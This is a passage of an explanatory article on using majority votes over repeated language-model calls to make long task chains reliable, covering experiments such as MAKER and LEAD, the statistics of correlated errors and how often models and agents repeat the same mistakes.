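A perfect run of a million steps shows that a cheap model's errors can be scattered enough for voting to remove all of them. But the task was about as favourable as one could choose. The prompt contained the algorithm. Every step had exactly one right answer, so code could count votes by comparing text. Each call needed to know only the previous move and the current state, which was twenty numbers in three lists. Half of all the moves shift the smallest disk one peg clockwise.

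The experiment was also run only once. It could have succeeded even if the true success rate were far below the 95% target, although the steady fall in undecided steps makes a very low rate unlikely.

Meyerson and colleagues anticipate two objections. The first is that a short program solves the puzzle instantly. They agree, but they chose the puzzle because they could make it as long as they wanted and test whether a model could keep carrying out clear instructions. They tested only this kind of execution, not insight, which includes finding the strategy. The second objection is that requiring zero errors is too strict, since real projects survive a few mistakes. They reply that this standard exposes rare failures that a laxer one would hide, and that some safety-critical systems need it.

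They acknowledge that the method requires someone to break the task into steps that the model usually gets right. For the few steps with abnormally high error rates, they suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that a particular phrasing doesn't cause every call to fail. They consider it an open question which tasks are hard to divide into such small steps.

In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model has to find the decomposition itself, whereas in the puzzle it was given. Some calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the results, and other calls vote for the best proposal. The system repeats this to a fixed depth of five, solves the small problems and combines the answers, voting at each stage. With gpt-4.1-mini, accuracy rose as k increased, reaching 100% for products of two five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers.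 This is encouraging, but every product still has one exact answer, and the standard way to break up a multiplication is in school textbooks.

Business tasks often don't divide into separate steps as cleanly as the puzzle does. To work out the value-added tax on a sale, one step might classify the product and later ones settle the jurisdiction, the rate and any exemptions. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) points out that a wrong classification can bias all the later decisions, and that passing work between calls can add errors of its own. The paper therefore treats the number of steps as something to tune, rather than assuming that more is better.

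### A shorter chain that voting could not save

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbe (2026) tried one-step calls with MAKER's voting rule on a different puzzle and got very different results. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other on a row of 2n + 1 cells, with one empty cell between them. The two colours must swap places by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over a single opposing checker. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 checkers on each side. As in MAKER, the prompt explained the strategy, and each call saw only the current board.

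The table gives the percentage of runs that solved the puzzle. LEAD is Pushkin and Abbe's own method.

| Model | Checkers per side (moves) | One answer per step | Vote with a lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 (143) | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 (168) | 0 | 16 | 52 |
| o4-mini | 13 (195) | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 (195) | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 (224) | 36 | 100 | 100 |
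| GPT-5.2 | 15 (255) | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 (288) | 4 | 96 | 100 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers per side, never with 15, and nearly always with 16. A few very hard steps can explain this pattern, but the length of the chain can't. Pushkin and Abbe sampled each step repeatedly and found error rates near zero on most steps. With 12 or more checkers per side, however, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a handful of steps, and GPT-5.2's error rate had similar peaks at 15. But on Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed below 8% at every step.

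The models usually chose the right move and then copied the board wrongly. A board with 13 checkers per side contains long runs of the same letter, and the models would drop or add one. These mistakes also repeated across attempts. On each of two especially hard steps, o4-mini gave only two different answers in 50 attempts, so all the wrong attempts gave the same answer. In Towers of Hanoi every disk has its own number, and Pushkin and Abbe suspect that numbering the checkers would make copying easier too.

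The result is a serious warning about voting, but a weaker one about MAKER as a whole. Pushkin and Abbe describe adding MAKER's voting rule to their baseline, but not its rule for discarding answers, so the zeros in the table show the effect of voting alone. MAKER's parser rejects positions with a missing disk. A version for this puzzle could count the checkers and reject a board with one missing, which is one cell too short. That check might have removed most of the errors that caused the zeros.

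LEAD gives the calls more context. It first draws eight answers for the current step and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, it prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting from the current board and also from the two or three boards before it. Each longer response implies an answer for the current step, and LEAD counts those answers until one leads by three. A model that makes an error when it starts from a particular board may get the same step right when it starts a few moves earlier. LEAD still accepts a wrong answer if all eight initial answers agree on it.

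For every model tested, calls that made a single move still got much further than calls that made as many moves as they could before a restart. But Pushkin and Abbe conclude that the smallest possible context is not always best, because a call given only the current board cannot detect that an earlier call damaged it.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik count MAKER as an example of the structure their theory of agent networks recommends, but note that MAKER's random voting works differently from the checks in their model. Their theory leaves out confident wrong answers, which made the vote fail in Checkers Jumping.

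### Reliability by calculation

*The Six Sigma Agent*, published in January 2026, applies the same method to office work such as reconciling invoices, routing support tickets and finding clauses in contracts. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. For each small action, the system makes five calls, preferably to different models. The answers rarely match word for word, so the system converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar answers and picks the largest group. If that group has less than 60% of the votes, the system adds four more answers at a time, up to a total of 13.

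The central calculation assumes that errors are independent and that each call is wrong 5% of the time. A majority of five is then wrong if at least three calls are wrong, which has probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116.

This is 0.116%, which matches the 0.11% in the paper's abstract apart from the rounding. For 13 votes, the paper incorrectly reports 3.4 errors per million, while the same formula gives about 1.0. The 3.4 figure is the standard that the system was meant to reach.

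The system also would not normally collect 13 votes. It stops if at least 60% of the first five votes agree, so three matching wrong answers can end the sampling, and the error rate can still be as high as 0.116%. The paper's case studies describe extra votes after splits of 3–2 and even 4–1, although both splits meet its stated threshold for stopping.

*The Six Sigma Agent* does include an analysis of correlated errors. It imagines that with probability ρ all the votes share one fate, so that they are all right or all wrong together, and that otherwise they are independent. The error rate of the vote is then

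ρ · p_e + (1 − ρ) · P,

where p_e is the error rate of one call and P is the error rate of an independent vote. The paper reports a correlation of 0.42 between calls to the same model, 0.18 with varied temperatures and about 0.08 with models from different families. Even at 0.08, the first term is 0.08 × 5%, or 0.4%. That is 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the target, and no number of extra votes reduces it.

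The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but an algebra error makes its formula give one minus the correct value. With 13 votes, the target of 3.4 errors per million allows a correlation of only about 0.00005. With 11 votes, the number in the paper's example, voting misses the target even when errors are independent, producing 5.8 errors per million.

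The evaluation doesn't establish whether voting works when errors are correlated, because its main results appear to be calculated rather than measured. According to an appendix, the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which assumes independent errors. An error rate of 3.4 per million is about one error in 300,000 actions, so measuring it would take millions of actions with known answers.

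One reported figure does look like an observation, and it fits poorly with the assumption that errors are independent. About 11% of actions produced a contested vote. If that means a split of 3–2 or closer, five independent calls with a 5% error rate should produce one on only 2.3% of actions. Errors that cluster on hard actions would explain the excess. So would tasks with more than one acceptable answer, which the paper reports came up occasionally in ticket routing.

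Testing whether errors are independent would take much less work than measuring the final error rate. The test would count collisions, as was done for MAKER, on actions with known answers. Two independent calls that are each wrong 5% of the time should both be wrong on one action in 400. With a correlation of 0.08, they would both be wrong on about one in 160. A few thousand actions would be enough to tell the difference.

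## What correlation does to a vote

A count of collisions shows that errors coincide, but not why. Resampled calls fail together, even though they don't influence one another, because they attempt the same step and some steps are harder for the model than others.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested this explanation on published logs of a small Llama model. In each of five sessions, the model had answered 500 competition maths problems 256 times each. Across all the problems, two attempts at the same problem had a correlation of about 0.40, almost all of which came from differences in difficulty between problems. A problem's success rate varied between sessions by hardly more than chance (a correlation of about 0.0007).

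### Easy steps and hard steps

In a mixture model, each step has a latent error rate q, the probability that the model fails on an attempt at that step. Choosing a step at random therefore also chooses a value of q, and each attempt at that step then fails independently with probability q.

For resampling, the mixture follows directly from how the calls work. De Finetti's theorem extends it to any sequence of right and wrong answers that could go on forever and whose order carries no information. Such answers behave as if someone had first drawn a hidden error rate and each attempt had then failed independently with that probability.

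The per-step error rate ε is the average of q over all steps. Two attempts at the same step are both wrong with a probability equal to the average of q², which exceeds ε² whenever q varies. The pairwise correlation ρ measures the excess:

ρ = (average of q² − ε²) / (ε(1 − ε)).

The top of the fraction is the variance of q, so ρ describes how much the steps differ in difficulty.

Suppose that 99.9% of steps are easy and fail 0.1% of the time, while 0.1% are hard and fail 70% of the time, always with the same wrong answer. The average error rate is 0.17%. If two attempts failed independently at that rate, both would be wrong on about three steps in a million. With this mix of steps, both are wrong on 491 in a million, nearly all of them hard steps, and the correlation ρ between their errors is about 0.29.

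### The failures that voting can't remove

As the number of votes at a step grows, the fraction of wrong votes settles at q. The vote is then almost surely right if q is below one half and almost surely wrong if q is above it. At exactly one half, it remains a coin flip. Averaging over all steps gives the failure rate of an unlimited vote,

F = (share of steps with q above ½) + ½ · (share of steps with q equal to ½).

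Anchan and Sen (2026) call this the shared-failure mass in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. In the example, F is 0.1%, because only the hard steps have q above one half.

The Towers of Hanoi experiment used a voting rule in which an answer wins once it leads by k votes. This rule approaches the same limit as k grows. The table shows the effect on chains built from these steps, with the hard steps placed at random. The "independent" columns show what a designer would predict from the average error rate alone.

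| Lead required (k) | Chance of getting a hard step right | Success over 1,000 steps, independent | Success over 1,000 steps, mixture | Success over 1,000,000 steps, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 30% | 18% | 18% | below 10^−700 |
| 2 | 16% | 99.7% | 43% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 7% | over 99.99% | 40% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 3% | over 99.99% | 38% | 99.999% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 37% | 100% |

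With a lead of three, the independence formula gives a million-step chain a 99.5% chance of success. In the mixture, a chain of that length contains about a thousand hard steps, and its chance of success is below 10^−360 no matter how large the lead is.

In a 1,000-step chain, voting helps at first, but too much of it lowers the chance of success. Requiring a two-vote lead removes nearly all the errors on easy steps, which would otherwise average about one per chain. Almost all the remaining errors are on hard steps, where more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. With unlimited votes, the chain succeeds only if it contains no hard steps, which has a probability of 0.999^1000, or 37%.

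### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for adding more votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If jurors choose between two verdicts, and each is independently right with the same probability above one half, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the jury grows. If that probability is below one half, larger juries do worse, so a single juror is best.

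Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that even when jurors differ in accuracy, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows, as long as the jurors' average accuracy is above one half. That average is over voters answering the same question, so a high average over steps doesn't guarantee that voting will help at every step. The model in the example is right 99.83% of the time on average, but at a hard step each of its votes has a 30% chance of being right, so Condorcet's second case applies there.

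Ladha (1991), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem in Light of de Finetti's Theorem*, applied the same mixture idea to correlated votes, and later showed that Condorcet's conclusion still holds if the average correlation between voters is small enough. In resampling, adding calls doesn't reduce the correlation, because it comes from the steps. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, state that as the number of agents voting grows, the variance of the share of correct votes falls to zero if their errors are independent, but only to ρε(1 − ε) if the errors have a fixed positive correlation. Adding agents then doesn't guarantee a reliable majority.

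### When there are many possible answers

Voting can still get a step with a high latent error rate right if the wrong answers differ from one another. As the number of votes grows, the winning answer becomes the modal answer, the one the model gives most often to that question. The vote is then right if the modal answer is right, even when most votes are wrong. With many possible answers, F is therefore the share of steps whose modal answer is wrong, plus a fraction of the steps where the top answers tie. This can't be larger than the share computed from the 50% rule, and it may be much smaller.

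In the logs that Bay and Yearick studied, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%. Voting could not solve the other 55%, although the model was sometimes right on many of them. On 88% of all the problems, the right answer appeared at least once in 256 attempts.

In the worked example, a hard step loses because the 70% of wrong votes all go to one answer. If they were split evenly among three wrong answers, each would get 23%, and the right answer would win with 30%. The lead is small, so the vote would need many calls. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a sharper bound than the one based on the margin alone. If the right answer has probability u and its closest rival v, the chance that N votes fail is at most

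A · (1 − (√u − √v)²)^N,

where A is the number of wrong answers. For 30% against 23%, this requires about 1,360 votes to bring the failure rate below 1%, while the bound based on the margin requires about 2,570.

The same expression limits the chance that a vote succeeds when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. At an original hard step, where one wrong answer has a 70% chance and the right one has 30%, a vote of 50 is right at most 1.3% of the time. Such cases are common on difficult questions. Li and Long took nine samples per problem from each of two models on the same 500 problems, and a wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 27% to 28% of the problems.

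The way votes are counted can therefore change F. At the hardest step of the Towers of Hanoi run, for example, exact matching kept the wrong votes split between two answers. A step with only two possible answers has no such protection, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

### Why ρ doesn't determine F

The simplest model of shared failure is the common shock, which *The Six Sigma Agent* used. With probability ρ all the attempts share one result, and otherwise they are independent. With unlimited votes only the shared failures remain, so

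F = ρε.

This formula is convenient because it needs only two measured numbers, but many other patterns of failure would produce the same two numbers. A correlation fixes the variance of the latent error rates, but F depends on how many of those rates lie above one half.

The variance does limit F, since rates far from the average are costly in variance. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with variance σ² exceeds its average by t or more with probability of at most σ²/(σ² + t²). Here σ² is ρε(1 − ε), and the distance from the average to one half is ½ − ε. Anchan and Sen therefore obtain

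F ≤ ρε(1 − ε) / (ρε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²).

This holds for any mixture with an average error rate below one half. In Anchan and Sen's example, ε = 5.5% and ρ = 0.12. The common-shock value of F is 0.7%, and the bounds are zero and 3.1%. The table gives three sets of steps with this average error rate and correlation.

| How the errors are spread over the steps | F | Success over 100 steps with unlimited votes |
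|---|---|---|
| A third of steps fail 17% of the time, and the rest never fail | 0 | 100% |
| Common shock: 0.7% of steps always fail, 11% never fail, and the rest fail 5.5% of the time | 0.7% | 52% |
| 3.1% of steps fail slightly more than half the time, and the rest fail 4.1% of the time | 3.1% | 4.5% |

Without voting, all three chains would succeed 0.35% of the time. Someone who ran each step twice and counted collisions could not tell the chains apart, even with unlimited data. They would need to estimate the distribution of q, which takes many attempts at each of many steps. The third case would require a very large number of attempts, because a rate just above one half is hard to distinguish from one just below it.

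In the worked example, F is 0.1%, which is between the 0.05% from the common-shock formula and the 0.2% from the bound. With unlimited votes, a 1,000-step chain would succeed 37% of the time at the true F, compared with 61% at the common-shock value and 14% at the bound.

### The effective number of samples

Another common summary of correlated attempts is the effective number of samples,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

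The formula comes from survey statistics. Five people from one household usually tell a pollster less than five people from five households, because members of a household resemble one another. The formula gives the number of independent attempts that would estimate average accuracy as precisely as N correlated ones. That number approaches 1/ρ as N grows, and reaches half of that limit when N is about 1/ρ.

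With ρ = 0.29, the ceiling on the effective number of attempts is about 3.5. A thousand attempts at one randomly chosen step therefore estimate the average error rate no more precisely than three or four attempts at different steps. Someone measuring ε should use the attempts on new steps. Bay and Yearick recommend reporting the effective number for this purpose, and they treat which answer a vote will choose as a separate question.

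A correlated vote can fail more or less often than an independent jury whose size equals the ceiling. In the worked example, three independent voters with an error rate of 0.17% would produce a wrong majority about nine times in a million. With the example's correlated errors, a vote of three is wrong about 787 times in a million, and an unlimited vote 1,000 times. In the first row of the table above, the ceiling is about eight. Nine independent voters with an error rate of 5.5% would still fail on about 0.005% of steps, while a large vote on that row's steps never fails.

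The difference arises because estimating average accuracy requires information about other steps, which more attempts at the same step can't provide. Voting only requires finding the most common answer at one step. Once the step is fixed, the attempts are independent, so more votes always help to find that answer, but they don't affect whether it is correct.

### Difficulty on a bell curve

The examples so far have only a few levels of difficulty. Gaussian one-factor models let it vary smoothly. Banks use one, known as the Vasicek model, to estimate how many loans may default at once. Each attempt gets a score

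√λ · W + √(1 − λ) · e,

where W is a standard normal random number shared by all attempts at a step, and e is another drawn separately for each attempt. The attempt fails if its score falls below a cutoff chosen to make the average error rate ε. In a large vote the separate parts cancel out, and the majority is wrong exactly when the shared part, √λ · W, is below the cutoff. This gives

F = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √λ),

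where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x.

The parameter λ is the correlation between the hidden scores. It can differ greatly from the plain correlation between failures, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) gives the formula for converting λ into the plain correlation. For ε = 5.5%, a plain correlation of 0.12 corresponds to a λ of about 0.34, and F is 0.3%. Using 0.12 as λ would give an F of 0.0002%, about 1,500 times too low.

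A better rule for combining the votes doesn't remove this limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) considers the best possible rule for a true-or-false question when the distribution of errors is known exactly. In the Gaussian model with equal correlations, that rule's error rate also levels off at F. Li and Hai prove that any rule based only on the votes also keeps a positive error rate when errors are more correlated on one kind of case than on the other.

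These results depend on the bell curve. Its tail never ends, so for any λ above zero some steps have a latent error rate above one half, and F is positive. The first row of the earlier table shows that positive correlation alone doesn't imply this. Turkmen and colleagues found that their Gaussian model closely matched how often several of twelve language models were wrong on the same medical question. But a long chain depends on steps that may be as rare as one in a million, and a good fit on thousands of questions is weak evidence about a tail that far out.

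### Requiring more than half the votes

A majority is a natural rule when the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Often they aren't, for instance when a committee of models approves or rejects changes to a program. Li and Hai study rules that accept a proposal if at least a chosen share τ of the votes approve it. In the Gaussian model, a large committee accepts with probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(a) − √(1 − λ) · Φ⁻¹(τ)) / √λ),

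where a is the chance that one member approves.

Suppose members approve 80% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, and λ is 0.5 for both. If the votes were independent, a large committee would make almost no mistakes with any threshold between 20% and 80%. With the correlation, a simple majority rejects 11.7% of good changes and accepts 11.7% of bad ones. Raising the threshold to 70% cuts the accepted bad changes to 4.3% but raises the rejected good ones to 25%. If good and bad changes are equally common and accepting a bad one does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the 70% threshold lowers the expected harm by about 27%.

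Near-unanimous approval can even be a warning sign. Suppose votes on good changes are almost independent, so about 80% of a large committee always approves, while on bad changes nearly all members vote the same way on each one, rejecting most but approving a few. A change with 99% approval is then probably bad. Li and Hai show that this can happen in their model whenever votes are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

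A further test compared ways of choosing the threshold, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold according to the loss from each kind of error, while assuming independence, reduced the average to 52.50. Also accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering the losses from different errors, although accounting for correlations changed the threshold in 41% of cases.

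In a chain, a high threshold can also pick out some of the hard steps. In the earlier example, hard steps fail 70% of the time. If a step passes only when at least 18 of 20 calls agree, easy steps miss the threshold about once in a million. At a hard step, the wrong answer gets 18 votes only 3.5% of the time, and the right answer practically never does. In a million-step chain, the threshold would let about 35 wrong answers through and set aside about a thousand steps, which something other than the vote would then have to settle. The threshold is useless where the model is almost always wrong, because at a step with a latent error rate of 99%, nearly all the calls agree, as they do at an easy step.

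### What a long chain needs

With independent errors and two possible answers, voting can carry a chain of any length if ε is below one half. In the mixture, unlimited votes still leave a failure rate of F per step. If the steps that fail are placed at random, the chain succeeds with probability

(1 − F)^L ≈ e^(−FL).

This is the compounding formula with F in place of ε. F must now be below about 1/L, whereas before ε only had to be below a constant. For an even chance of completing a million steps, F can be at most seven in ten million, and for a 95% chance it can be at most five in a hundred million. Anchan and Sen likewise note that the error rate of any vote of finite size must shrink in proportion to 1/L.

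As long as F is positive, unlimited voting lengthens the chain by a factor of only about ε/F. In the worked example, a chain without voting has an even chance of reaching 408 steps. Unlimited voting extends that to 693 steps, and voting to a lead of two extends it to 819. If the hard steps were ten times rarer, unlimited voting would extend it to about 6,930.

The average error rate ε is a poor guide to whether F is low enough. If one step in a million is hard and fails 70% of the time, such steps add less than one in a million to ε. To show with 95% confidence that F is below one in a million, someone would have to sample about three million steps at random, call the model enough times at each to identify the modal answer, and find no step where that answer is wrong. The Towers of Hanoi run succeeded because very few of its million steps, and perhaps none, had a wrong modal answer. In Checkers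 Jumping with 195 moves, a single bad step makes F about 0.5%, and o4-mini had a handful.

### When clustered failures help

Voting is less effective when errors are correlated between attempts at the same step, but correlation between different steps can raise the chance that a chain finishes without errors, because several failures in one chain do no more damage than one.

In chains of 1,000 steps with unlimited voting, an F of 0.1% means an average of one bad step per chain. If every chain contains exactly one, all the chains fail. If the bad steps are scattered at random, 37% of the chains contain none and succeed. If they all fall in a tenth of the chains, with about ten in each, the other 90% succeed. F and ρ can be the same in all three cases, because neither depends on how the bad steps are distributed among the chains.

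Anchan and Sen saw a hint of such clustering in chains without voting, when a small OpenAI model kept the running balance of a ledger. They multiplied the success rates of the steps and predicted that the model would complete 46% of ledgers with 20 transactions and 1% of those with 50. It completed 50% and 6%. They note that the predictions would be too low if failures clustered on hard ledgers. There were only 100 ledgers of each length, so the difference at 20 transactions could easily be chance.

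When errors cluster, a larger share of chains succeed, but the others are no easier. Rerunning a failed chain from the start with the same steps and prompts gives the model the same hard steps again.

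## How often the same model repeats its own mistakes

A vote can pick the right answer at a step despite many mistakes if the wrong answers differ, but it fails if the model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Researchers measure how often a model repeats a mistake by giving it the same problem many times and comparing its wrong answers.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects repeated errors. The main comparison ran Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with its reasoning turned on and off, at two sizes (8 and 32 billion parameters). The setting doesn't change the model itself, so differences in size or training can't explain a difference between the two modes.

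Four other models, from the Olmo and Gemma families, served as a check, bringing the total to eight model settings. Each setting answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 answers. The problems came from three open-ended maths sets (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice tests (GPQA-Diamond, with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, with ten).

Althoubi's measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the index is

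Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. If four of six wrong answers are alike and the other two match nothing, the index is 12/30, or 0.4. It is 1 if all six match and 0 if none do. The collisions counted in the Towers of Hanoi run were broader, since the two wrong votes didn't have to match.

Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.133. For the smaller model, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond.

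A model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the comparison could be skewed if the remaining mistakes come from harder problems. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems without reasoning and to only 25 with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model had answered wrongly at least twice in each mode. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems. The other nine all showed a rise, with a median of 0.124. The size of the effect on any one benchmark is uncertain, and the ten comparisons cover only two models.

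### Why voting didn't suffer

On MATH-500, voting helped about equally whether or not the models reasoned, although it should help less when wrong answers are more alike. A vote of eight answers removed 25.0% of the errors that a single answer would make for the models that reasoned, and 24.9% for those that didn't.

When most of the eight answers to a problem were right, the vote was almost never wrong. Althoubi calls the problems where fewer than half the answers are right the danger zone. There the right answer can win only if the wrong ones split, and reasoning seems to make that rarer. The right answer won on 9.8% of these problems for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, though a difference this small could be chance. Reasoning also shrank the danger zone, which offsets any such loss. In Qwen3, it fell from 36.9% of problems to 13.6%, averaged over the ten comparisons.

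The effects cancel only on MATH-500, and only in the share of errors that voting removes. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16.3% of errors with reasoning and 9.1% without. Reasoning also leads to far fewer wrong final answers. Multiplying the danger zone by the share of it that voting fails to correct gives a rough estimate of F, the failure rate of an unlimited vote. This is about 32% without reasoning and 12.3% with it. The second figure would be 11.6% if the wrong answers had stayed as scattered as before.

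Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight model settings and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3, one common confidence signal, a high probability for the words of the final answer, was associated with right answers when the model didn't reason first and with wrong answers when it did. The experiment used only eight answers per problem, so it can't rule out a small benefit in larger votes.

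### Agreement on the wrong answer

In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled each question fifteen times and, according to Althoubi's summary, found that these errors stay as common or become more common as models grow. They also tested semantic entropy, a standard way to detect errors by measuring how much repeated answers differ in meaning. When a model's wrong answers varied, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 88% of the time. For self-consistent errors the figure was 46%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

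On hard questions, voting can make a right answer less likely on most problems and still raise average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond from two small models. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%. For Llama-3-8B, it made a right answer less likely on 65.7%, and average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%. Many of the losses are small, since a question that the model gets right 5% of the time can lose only 5 percentage points, while one where the right answer is the most common, at 40%, can gain 60.

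Setting aside steps where the votes fall short of a high threshold, as the last section suggested, can still let wrong answers through. Among the questions with the highest agreement in Bahuguna's data, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. These are small models on a very hard test, and Llama's single answers often agreed with each other even though they were hardly better than guessing among four options.

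In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this agreement comes only from a fixed preference for certain answers, as the mixture model assumes. They used several batches of votes on each question. For each batch, they estimated the LLM's preferences from the other batches on the same question and simulated independent votes with those preferences. They then compared the simulated and observed agreement in batches that settled on a wrong answer. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the observed agreement.

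For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. Preferences that shift between batches could explain the rest. The GPT-4.1 batches came from a public data set with a different sampling procedure, so data collection may have caused any shift. If preferences shift between sessions, votes from one session share that session's bias, and a large vote may look more certain than it should.

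### Where more votes stop helping

Voting can reach its limit quickly on planning tasks. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models plan responses to disasters by connecting specialised tools, such as one that maps floods. In one set of runs, a single plan from Qwen3.5-9B was right on 107 of 183 tasks. Voting among four plans raised this to between 124 and 129, and it stayed in that range as the number of plans increased to 34. Meanwhile, the number of tasks with at least one right plan kept growing, to 159.

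The final vote was therefore wrong on 54 tasks. On 30 of them, the model produced a correct plan that lost the vote, and on the other 24 it never produced one. Few of the losses came from strict marking. When Chen and colleagues examined 60 such losses from their experiments, 57 of the winning plans used a wrong tool or passed the wrong information between tools.

Voting over a few calls also changed results little on other material. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models reading legal documents, three-call votes on identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote of three Gemini calls scored 77.4, slightly below a single call at 78.5. The calls tended to make the same mistake, such as counting one person twice after a change of camera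 shot.

### Agents that always succeed or always fail

Successes and failures also cluster by task when whole agents are rerun, even though a run may contain dozens of steps. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 real software issues. The agent solved 77 issues every time and 28 never, and its average success rate was 68%. If every issue had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have solved about seven issues every time, and practically none would have gone unsolved in all eight runs.

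The table gives the same breakdown for other agents. The counts depend on the number of runs, because a task run more times is more likely to have mixed results.

| Study and agent | Runs per task | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, coding | 8 | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, small coding agent | 8 | 65% | 27% | 8% |
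| Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, coding with DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| *ORAgentBench* (2026), planning and scheduling problems | 3 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| *Bank-World* (2026), banking with Gemini | 8 | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| *Bank-World*, banking with Opus | 8 | 32% | 44% | 24% |

Voting can help only on tasks that an agent solves in some runs but not others, and only if it succeeds more often than it repeats any one kind of failure. If the majority result of the eight runs became the final result for each task, the counts from Shen and colleagues imply that the agent would solve between 66% and 71% of the issues, compared with 68% for a single run. Someone who could recognise a successful run could reach 81% by keeping any run that worked. Even a modest gain from voting would be hard to achieve in practice, because two correct changes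 to a program rarely match word for word.

Milletarì and Kundu note that an agent with no successes in its recorded runs may still have some chance of success. After eight failures in eight runs, that chance could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, an agent that solves a task in all eight runs could still fail it up to 31% of the time.

A stable overall score can also hide what happens on individual tasks. When Nguyen reran an unchanged agent on the same 128 tasks, its overall score changed by only 1.17 percentage points. The agent always failed or always succeeded on most of the tasks, so those tasks couldn't contribute to the change.

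Runs of the same model can take very different steps and still fail on the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs and found that two attempts usually diverged within the first 1% of their text, even at temperature zero. In one pair, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. Only the second solved the task. DeepSWE-preview's average success rate was 34.4%. If each run had independently had that chance of solving each task, five runs would have solved 88% of tasks at least once and 0.5% every time. The actual figures were 53% and 16%, so different wording and actions are poor evidence that errors are independent.

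### When identical runs vary widely

By contrast, Gemini had mixed outcomes on 19 of 25 banking tasks. Results can also vary widely when work is given a score instead of a pass or fail. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each and scored each resulting program by the chance that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. Scores typically varied more between identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0107, than between combinations, whose six averages had a spread of 0.0095.

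Simple voting doesn't work on such a task because every run produces a different program. The variation is useful if there is a way to rank the results. Choosing the attempt that did best on separate test data out of three, after rejecting any that broke the rules on data use, raised the final score by a median of 0.0081. But the experiment used only one task, so it can't show whether failures cluster on hard tasks.

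### Estimating the failures that voting can't remove

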